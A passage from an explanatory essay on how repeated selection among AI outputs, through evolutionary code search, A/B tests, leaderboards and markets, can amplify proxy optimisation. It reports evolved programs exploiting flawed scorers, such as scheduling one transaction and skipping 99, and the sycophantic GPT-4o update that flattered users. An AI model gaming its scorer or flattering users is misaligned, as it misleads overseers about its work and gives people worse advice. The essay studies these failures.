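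The program buys the bad itinerary only if that itinerary is among the picks, has the best score, and is bought without a check on how long the journey takes. If the extreme option is a plan too long for any one run to write, it never reaches the selector. If the traveller sees the winner and refuses it, she avoids that itinerary, but the next cheapest may include one night in an airport.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the same danger in a single, very capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is safe, but maximising the score is catastrophic unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In the paper's example, an agent that writes software for an electricity grid would do little damage by acting at random, because even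 getting a change accepted takes skill.

They also prove that the right limit on capability avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. The proof concerns one agent, and a million weak agents with a selector may together be far less capable than the agent it describes. If their joint search does match that agent's, the limit has to cover every candidate compared, whether by an agent or by the selector. If each run keeps the best-scoring of a thousand independently drawn plans, and a company then picks the best of a million runs by the same score, the company gets the best-scoring of a billion plans, just as it would from one unlimited run.

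## What changes when successful results are passed on to the next attempt?

A company that keeps the best of a million independent runs carries out one round of selection. It could instead do the runs in batches, starting each batch from the best result of the previous one. This is cumulative selection, and it can get much further with the same number of candidates.

Suppose a programmer has the compute to generate 800 versions of a function. If she generates them all at once and keeps the best, she gets log<sub>2</sub> 800 = 9.6 selection bits. She can instead generate eight, keep the best, ask the model for eight edited versions of it, and continue this way for 100 rounds in total. Each round then provides 3 selection bits, for a total of up to 300.

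The bits from each round add up because the edits accumulate. Picking the best of 8 makes any given edit at most eight times as likely to go forward as picking at random would. A particular series of 100 edits can therefore become at most 8<sup>100</sup> times as likely, which is 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. By contrast, choosing once among 800 finished versions can make any version at most 800 times as likely.

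The figure of 300 is a ceiling, and real searches fall well short of it. Every round has to bring fresh variation, and the next round has to inherit the gain. If the model ignores the winner and starts again from nothing, 100 rounds of eight are just 800 separate draws, and she is back to 9.6 bits. (The copies that passed notes along in the lock example had both, since each tried new digits and kept the old ones.)

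### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the gain from a round of selection with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. Heritability is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit on average. If a flock yields 4 kg of wool per sheep and the farmer breeds only from sheep that average 5 kg, the selection differential is 1 kg. With a heritability of 0.4, their lambs will average 4.4 kg as adults.

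The same formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from 100 rounds of best-of-8. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how the total gain, measured in standard deviations of the first batch, depends on how much of each winner's lead passes to the next batch and whether later batches vary as much as the first.

| Spread of quality within each batch | Gain if the next batch inherits the whole lead | Gain if it inherits half |
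|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 142 | 71 |
| Shrinks by 10 per cent a round | 14 | 7 |
| Halves every round | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The best of 800 independent draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the spread of results halves every round, splitting those draws across 100 rounds does worse than making them all at once, even if each round perfectly inherits the best result so far.

When an attempt scores well by luck, the next attempt doesn't inherit that luck. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined several automatic methods for designing scaffolds, which are sequences of model calls for solving a problem, in this case competition mathematics. The methods selected the best scaffolds from only three noisy test runs. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the selected scaffolds ten times, their scores fell, and a plain majority vote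 did better than any of them.

Editing can also make a program worse. If edited programs are on average one standard deviation worse than their parent, the best of eight improves on the parent by only 0.42 standard deviations a round. If they are two standard deviations worse, the best of eight is usually worse than the parent, and quality declines unless the old version stays available.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

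AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies cumulative selection to computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. A person writes a scorer, which runs a candidate program and gives it a number, and supplies a few simple programs to start from.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs in its population.
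3. A language model reads them, along with any advice from the user, and writes changed versions.
4. The scorer runs each new program.
5. The higher-scoring ones join the population from which the next round draws, and the loop returns to step 2.

No single call to the model has to achieve much, because the population keeps the result for later calls. In each call, the model reads a few programs and writes a change. Software copies text exactly, so anything the model doesn't change is passed on intact.

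In most of the experiments, each program searched for a mathematical object instead of writing one down directly, and had a fixed time (say 100 seconds) to improve on the best object found so far. Later rounds therefore inherited both the programs and the best object. One slow call to the model could start a low-compute search through millions of objects. The final result often came from a chain of specialised programs that searched broadly at first and made fine adjustments later. Georgiev and colleagues found this especially useful on harder problems, where one search method might not find a good solution by itself. Limiting each call, or each program's running time, doesn't limit how far such a chain can go.

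### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. They also report cases where it failed to reach known results.

In one of the failures, AlphaEvolve did much better after it was given a hint. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave as many grid points as possible out of the set. In a *q* by *q* grid, where *q* is a perfect square, mathematicians knew how to leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points. AlphaEvolve on its own left out only on the order of *q* log *q*, which is far fewer when *q* is large. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that *q*<sup>3/2</sup>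 was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found sets that left out the full amount.

The search works best when small improvements raise the score. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Scoring by the number of touching cylinders does not reward near misses, and scoring by the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at results within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

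They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scorer. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere, the scorer may check only a finite number of points, and a function that dips below zero between them can pass.

Runs that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model produces worse ideas on average but different ones, and that each round needs this variation. On an easy problem, many runs with the cheapest model were the least expensive way to beat the published result, at a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

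### How much does the evolution add?

These results compare AlphaEvolve with published mathematics, so they don't show whether the same model would have done as well without the evolution. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems with a budget of $20 each. They ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and two simple alternatives. One had the model write programs independently and kept the best. The other showed the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores.

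Independent draws equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second method did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual results. AlphaEvolve's published results were often better. In the kissing problem, the goal is to have as many equal balls as possible touch a central one. AlphaEvolve reached 593 in 11 dimensions, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

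Human choices about where to search mattered more than the method. On one problem, all the methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, the methods all reached 0.3482.

A fair comparison also has to count tokens, because a request to edit a program includes the program and part of the archive, and so uses far more tokens than a fresh request. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and found that an evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as an independent one. To compensate, they gave independent sampling about six times as many attempts. They also disqualified programs that had cheated the scorer.

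| Task | Evolution's lead with equal numbers of candidates | Evolution's lead with equal numbers of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 0% | 0% |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution does best there because editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. Consistent with this, Gideoni and colleagues found that on their version of the problem, independent draws did worst, and the method that passed on random working programs matched AlphaEvolve. So passing on programs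 seems to have helped on this problem, even with almost no selection by score.

Oved and colleagues call their margins lower bounds. They had too few independent samples to match the full evolutionary runs, so the comparison stops about a fifth of the way through each run, when independent sampling had nearly levelled off but evolution was still improving. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved programs for managing mobile networks, reports a similar pattern with 64 candidates per run. Evolution kept improving while plain prompting gained little after the first samples, though the test measured the budget in candidates rather than tokens.

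### Short family trees

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the gains are often small. The study recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four evolutionary systems, and traced every winning program back to its first ancestor. The typical line of descent had only six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most rounds were spent on branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

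If 100 candidates are divided evenly over six steps, each step is a choice among about 17, and the six choices together can provide at most about 24 bits. That is well above the 6.6 bits from choosing once among 100, but far below what 100 rounds of cumulative selection could provide.

The models also produced little new variation. About 30 per cent of the lines of code they added were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same family of programs, and this share grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. Many edits only adjusted numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let a standard optimiser try 24 settings of the numbers in each. In 13 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run.

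Adding more rounds is therefore not always the best use of a budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, varied the number of separate runs and the number of rounds in each. On one task with a small budget, one system did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and another with 36 runs of 22 rounds. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, raised average scores by 12.3 per cent over the strongest comparable method just by distributing model calls better among parallel runs.

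### An agent that keeps a laboratory notebook

Besides code, an agent might inherit an understanding of why its last attempt failed. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that searches for recurring patterns in DNA using a version of the scientific method. In each round, it states a hypothesis, predicts the score, writes code, tests it and compares the result with the prediction. One of its algorithms outperformed a standard tool.

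Smith then tested ten versions of the loop, most of them with parts removed, against independent attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten failed to beat the best of 15 independent attempts that began from a simple prompt. The full version averaged 0.79 after 15 rounds, compared with an expected 0.85 for the best of the 15 attempts. It also used seven to eight times as many tokens. In the versions that made predictions, the score fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time.

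The version given the least information did best, averaging 0.89. It received only the problem, the rules for testing, a baseline program and its last attempt. On new data, its advantage disappeared. Its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best program from the independent attempts. This is one researcher's work on one task with one model, but it suggests that passing on the last attempt may help more than passing on a long record of reasoning.

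An agent's work between tests can still help. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents that ran their own experiments before submitting a program did better than otherwise identical agents that could not. They also did better than OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve.

### Exploits have descendants too

Cumulative selection preserves whatever scores well, including ways of cheating the scorer. In the transaction-scheduling task, programs had to arrange 100 transactions to finish quickly, but the scorer didn't check that all 100 were included. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, two of one system's forty runs found programs that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. Their scores were about four times the best earlier result.

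In the worst run in Oved and colleagues' later paper, the 69 top-scoring programs all used such an exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Under independent sampling, an exploit that turns up once in a thousand draws stays that rare, although it may still win. In an evolving population, it spreads because the winner becomes a parent. Disqualifying the winner then does little good, because the runner-up is often its descendant. Oved and colleagues had to leave out three runs in which every leading program was an exploit.

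Milder overfitting builds up in the same way. In one of Smith's runs, the score used for selection kept rising, while the score on new data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Pelleriti and colleagues compared contest programs' public scores with their scores on hidden tests, and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems.

### Inheritance between deployments

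In these experiments, a single program manages the population. Once AI systems are in use, results can also pass between runs by less organised routes, even if no agent remembers anything. These routes differ in how accurately they copy results and how long each round takes.

An agent that saves a program where another can read it passes on an exact copy, including any errors. Notes are less reliable. When a conversation in *AgenticEvolve* grows too long, the agent replaces it with its own summary. The programs and their scores remain intact, but the agent may lose earlier experimental findings that the summary omits. Rounds can be short. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) report that 100 rounds of OpenEvolve took about ten minutes, or six seconds each. At that pace, the programmer's 800 versions would take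 80 minutes.

Files can also connect runs that should be separate. In Smith's study, a temporary leak let two supposedly independent runs read the project's leaderboard and submit exact copies of an archived winner. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and files on a large scale.

Published numbers and programs can also be copied exactly, so anyone can start from them. On one problem, AlphaEvolve had found a function with 50,000 steps that gave a bound of 0.96102. The program evolved in *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) reached only 0.9512 from scratch, but it reached 0.96258 after a person adapted it to start from AlphaEvolve's function. *TurboEvolve* (2026) makes this a regular part of the search by starting new runs from pools of outside solutions. Passing on results through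 publication usually takes weeks or months, because somebody has to write up a result and somebody else has to notice it. Failures mostly go unpublished, so the next team may repeat them.

**Reused instructions.** People copy prompts that work, and developers build them into products. An exact copy of a prompt can still produce different results. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt and context ten more times. The typical new program ran without trouble but differed from the original and achieved about 76 per cent of its score. A prompt can also carry knowledge that the search would otherwise have to rediscover. ShinkaEvolve reached the published bound for packing circles in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one of three with a bare description. A round lasts as long as it takes someone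 to see that an instruction works and copy it, which may be minutes within a company and months between strangers.

Developers can train a new model on logs of what earlier models did. This is the least reliable way to pass on any single result, because training shifts the model's tendencies and doesn't reliably store a copy. A habit that appears in a tenth of the logs will probably carry over, but a solution that appears in one log in a million may not. Selection happens when the logs are filtered before training, for example by user ratings or automatic tests. If nobody filters them, the new model inherits the old one's habits without any selection.

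These rounds are also the slowest, since training and releasing a model usually takes months. If a developer trains each new model on the best-rated thousandth of the logs, every round provides at most about 10 selection bits. At two models a year, reaching the 300-bit ceiling would take 15 years, while the programmer's loop could reach it in 80 minutes. But every copy of the new model starts with whatever the training has passed on, whereas a useful file helps only the agents that open it.

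## What do companies and users select when they choose between versions?

A company may take months to train a new model, but it changes its product much more often by rewriting the instructions, adjusting the surrounding software or releasing a slightly retrained model under the same name. Companies commonly use A/B tests to decide which of these changes to keep. They split users at random into two groups, give one the current version and the other the new one, and compare how the groups behave. Because the split is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the change. The company then gives everyone the version with the better figures.

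Those figures can be any proxy the company records, such as thumbs-up ratings, the number of messages sent or the share of users who come back the next day. A company with a popular product can detect tiny differences in them. Suppose half of all users normally return the next day, and a change raises that share by half a percentage point. A test with about 160,000 users in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level.

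### One bit per update

A long series of A/B tests is a form of cumulative selection in which updates play the role of mutations. If companies keep the updates that retain users, an assistant could become steadily better at retaining them.

Retention is a tempting metric because it is closely tied to revenue and much easier to measure than whether someone got good advice. Accurate answers bring people back, but a version may also bring them back by agreeing with whatever they say, ending every answer with another question, or hiding ignorance that might send them to a competitor.

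The process is slow, because each choice between two versions provides at most one selection bit. By one count, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had 92 changes in October 2025. If each had beaten the previous version in a retention test, the month would have provided at most 92 bits. The programmer who generated eight versions of a function at a time could reach that total in about 25 minutes.

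The true figure is almost certainly much lower. Many of the changes presumably fixed bugs or added features that Anthropic would have released anyway, and a decision that doesn't depend on the test involves no selection. When nine in ten updates pass, the average decision provides about half a bit. Chance also accounts for some of the selection, because a test of two equally good versions still produces a winner. The count leaves out any updates that failed and never reached users. But if ten of the 92 changes had passed a real test of retention and ten other updates had failed one, the month would have provided at most 20 bits.

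### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

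The new model then went through OpenAI's usual review. The results of offline tests, which use fixed sets of tasks, were generally good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who talk to each new model before release said it felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it.

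OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good figures. It released the model on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was too flattering, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose a version of ChatGPT in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. The clear winner was a version known inside the company as HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to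 come back to it daily.

The report gives no exact numbers. If five of 50 candidates had reached users, the offline tests would have provided 3.3 bits of selection and the users 2.3.

OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the problem before the release.

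### Training and selection

The flattery came from training, so users would have received it even if OpenAI had released the same candidate without an A/B test. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up ratings, and that this reward was easy to over-optimise, like the reward models in the best-of-*n* experiments.

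Selection by users favoured the release. OpenAI says it launched the model because of positive signals from people who had tried it. If those people had been indifferent, the testers' doubts might have stopped the launch.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the mistake because it used much the same proxy as the training. Training rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on the test too. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is also what a brief A/B test measures.

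Public complaints then acted as another selector. The company had overruled staff who raised doubts before the release, but it found the public harder to ignore. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Complaints like this led the company to withdraw the update in about three days.

A version of an AI system can win an A/B test and still draw a wave of complaints, and both results can be accurate. The test adds up the reactions of everyone in it, so many people who mildly enjoy flattery can outweigh a few who can't stand it, while complaints come mostly from the people who mind most.

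Complaints are also better at removing obvious flattery than subtle flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and the flattery survived along with those improvements. Similarly, a gene can spread because it lies close to a favoured one, which biologists call hitchhiking.

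OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI had better tests for flattery by then, but it was still trying to raise daily users, one of the figures that had favoured HH.

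Lambert thinks the episode was an error in training and measurement rather than an attempt to hook people. Staff who train model behaviour at several companies told him, in his words, that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That may well be true, but a company can still select for retention if the people who choose which version to release consider it.

### The best of 27 private models

Developers can also use a public ranking to choose between versions. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 per cent of the time.

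Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for images. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Choosing the best of 27 is 4.8 selection bits. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

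How much this inflates a rating is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants have an average rating of 1,200. They say in one place that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, and in another that testing ten raises it by about 100. If the variants' ratings follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so the result depends mainly on the assumed spread.

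Arena replied with the same objection, that the spread was arbitrary. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically shifts a rating by about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real site, Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly points out that this gap is within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still gains four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

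Arena adds that any advantage from luck disappears as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Willison had complained that the site's first response ignored developers picking the best of dozens of private models. Under its policy, updated in September 2025, the site still lists only generally available models, so readers don't see how the rejected variants scored.

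New votes remove only the part of the lead that came from luck. A variant that voters actually prefer stays ahead however many people vote. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, which holds as long as voters prefer better answers. If voters also reward flattery, for example, the developer will find the variant that flatters most effectively, and further votes will confirm its lead.

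### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Controlled experiments suggest that users often prefer replies that take their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online forum had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

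Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use the same source again, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. The flattery made them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

These figures probably overstate the appeal of flattery. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the other chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may simply have disliked being told off. Participants also reported only whether they expected to come back, and people don't always return when they say they will.

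In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The flattering version would have won an A/B test that counted only these choices, and the test would not have shown that its advice was no better.

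In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with an assistant, and those given a flattering one felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of a neutral assistant (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A company that measures only what happens in its own app would miss this difference.

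Participants received a bonus for completing all 12 conversations, so the experiment couldn't show whether flattery brings people back by choice. Employees' accounts of the HH test suggest that it does, but the newspaper gives no figures. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a test of immediate preference would favour flattery, but weaker evidence that a test of retention would. The evidence also mostly concerns personal advice. For the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, because flattery makes the most difference there. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet probably cares more about whether it works than about being flattered.

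### How strong is this search?

Choosing between versions is a weak search compared with training. An A/B test may record a million people's reactions, but it uses them only to choose between two versions. Training can use each of those reactions to make a particular kind of answer more or less likely. Thumbs-up ratings therefore probably changed GPT-4o much more when used as a reward in training than when used to compare versions in a test.

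When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena examples in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on requests from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. That gain would be about 200 points on the site's rating scale, which can be roughly compared with the 38 points between the two versions of the larger model that they had submitted. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. But even a quarter of it would be more than 38 points.

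A weak search can still have a large effect if training has already produced an extreme candidate. Suppose each new version has a one in five chance of being badly sycophantic, and users like those versions best. A company that releases one version without testing it on users has a 20 per cent chance of releasing a sycophantic one. If it tests five and releases the users' favourite, the chance rises to 67 per cent, although choosing among five provides only 2.3 bits of selection. The update then reaches all users at once, and in April 2025 that was 500 million people a week.

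The search would become much stronger if a program generated the variants. In a loop much like AlphaEvolve's, a language model could write thousands of versions of an assistant's instructions, which would be scored by users' behaviour. With 500 million weekly users and 160,000 in each group, a company could test about 3,000 versions at once. Choosing the best would provide nearly 12 selection bits. If each round took a week and started from the last winner, the process could provide at most about 600 bits a year.

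Some of that would be lost to luck, because among 3,000 equally good versions, the luckiest would appear to retain about 0.4 percentage points more users than average, nearly as much as the real improvement in the earlier example. The company could address this by retesting the top few on new users. Making sure that thousands of untested versions were safe to give to the public would be harder. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for running A/B tests, in September 2025, but that doesn't show that it plans a search of this kind.

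Memory and personal settings could divide the search among users, with each assistant adapting to one person's reactions. Such an assistant doesn't have to please the average user, and company-wide tests might not show how it behaves with that person. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Simulated users would remove the weekly wait for A/B test results. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* uses language models to predict how people would respond, drawing on thousands of past tests from the website Upworthy. After calibration against human data, the predictions recovered the effect of the changes, but only with particular methods. Nobody can check beforehand that the necessary conditions hold for a new change, and they are less likely to hold the more that change differs from past ones. An automatic search would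 keep moving towards versions unlike any that people had tried, where simulated users are least reliable. It could run thousands of rounds in the time of one A/B test and end with an assistant that real users dislike.

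## Does market competition make up for the limited search of each competitor?

An A/B test compares versions that one company has made, but customers also choose between companies. Each company can examine only a small fraction of the products it could sell. If customers keep buying whatever works, a market could arrive at products that none of the companies would have found by planning. Economists have argued since 1950 about how far markets do this.

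### Survival without calculation

Textbook economics assumes that firms choose whatever earns the most profit, but one objection is that managers don't know enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian dropped the assumption and described the economy as an "adoptive mechanism" that selects among the things firms try. According to Econlib's article about him, he argued that the managers of surviving firms would have come close to maximising profit "by luck or by design".

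Suppose a thousand bakers open shops in a thousand similar villages, and each sets the price of a loaf in pounds by rolling a die. A loaf costs £2.50 to make, and nobody will pay more than £3.50. The bakers who rolled a 1 or a 2 lose money on every loaf, and those who rolled a 4 or more sell nothing. About 167 survive, all charging £3. A visitor might think that they had studied their costs and their customers. In fact none of them did any searching, and the market did all the selecting. (Keeping one price out of six is about 2.6 selection bits.)

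Milton Friedman made a stronger version of the claim in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that firms may set prices by habit or guesswork, but those whose choices are far from the most profitable ones will not stay in business for long. He concluded that economists can treat the survivors as if they had maximised profit, just as one can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that he calculates the angles.

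Alchian's readers still disagree about what he showed. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) points out that evolutionary economists credit his article with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, attribute to him both the idea that real firms can't maximise profit and the idea that economists can model them as if they did.

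If the as-if argument holds for AI, a market of systems that each search only a little could behave like one optimiser that searches far more than any of them. That would seriously weaken the bounded-search objection.

### What the as-if argument needs

Sidney Winter, in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), objected that selection improves behaviour only if firms keep behaving the same way. If the bakers pick a new price at random every morning, those who charged £3 yesterday are no more likely than the others to charge it today, so heritability in the breeder's equation is zero. Successful firms also have to grow. If profitable bakers spend their earnings instead of opening second shops, their way of pricing doesn't spread.

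Winter also pointed out that a market tests only the behaviour that circumstances have called for. The surviving bakers have a good price for today's flour, but nobody knows what they would do if flour doubled in price. A market also can't select what nobody has tried. A price of £3.40 would earn more than £3, but no baker tries it because it isn't on the die.

Even when all of this goes well, competition may select for the wrong thing. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) that wealth tends to flow to the investors whose rules make it grow fastest in the long run, who need not be the rational ones. For example, a firm might put all its capital each year into ventures that triple it half the time and otherwise lose nine-tenths of it. It gains 55 per cent a year on average, but one good year and one bad year together leave it with 30 per cent of what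 it had, so it will almost certainly dwindle. A rival that risks a quarter of its capital on the same ventures gains only 14 per cent a year on average, but a good year and a bad year together leave it 16 per cent richer, so it survives.

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley tested Friedman's claim in a model of a whole economy. When firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, selection favours the profit maximisers, but the economy may still fail to become efficient. When firms can also raise money from investors, selection may not even favour the profit maximisers. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) has a more encouraging result for traders. The market favours those with the most accurate beliefs if all traders are equally patient and can insure against every possible event, though it may not if they can't insure against everything.

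A market can make up for the search its members don't do if they try enough different things, they keep and pass on what worked, conditions stay the same for long enough, and survival depends on what people care about. The AI industry clearly meets only the second of these requirements. Companies build each model on what they learned from the last and copy one another's successful features within months.

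Variety is more limited. A customer's choice among six large providers is worth 2.6 bits, as much as the bakers' die, and the providers' models share many of their mistakes. Conditions also change too fast for market shares to separate good companies from bad. If one company grows by 30 per cent a year and another by 20 per cent, the ratio of the first's size to the second's takes about 29 years to grow tenfold. By then, both will have replaced their products dozens of times. Companies probably do most of the search themselves, by testing products and copying rivals, long before any of them goes bankrupt.

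The last condition is the hardest to judge because profit is a proxy. Economists have built models of AI markets in which the condition fails completely and others in which it holds well enough.

### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines produce both goods for people and more machines. Each machine needs electricity, which is in fixed supply, and lasts one round of production. Its software contains a number, *h*. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself, including the software, and then devotes the rest of its output to goods for people. Firms buy the machines and decide how much electricity to give them, so people can always unplug one.

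A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are a million units of electricity, and a machine that receives *e* units produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output. People get the most goods when there are a million machines and each receives one unit of electricity. Each machine then produces two units of output, of which one replaces the machine and the other is goods for people.

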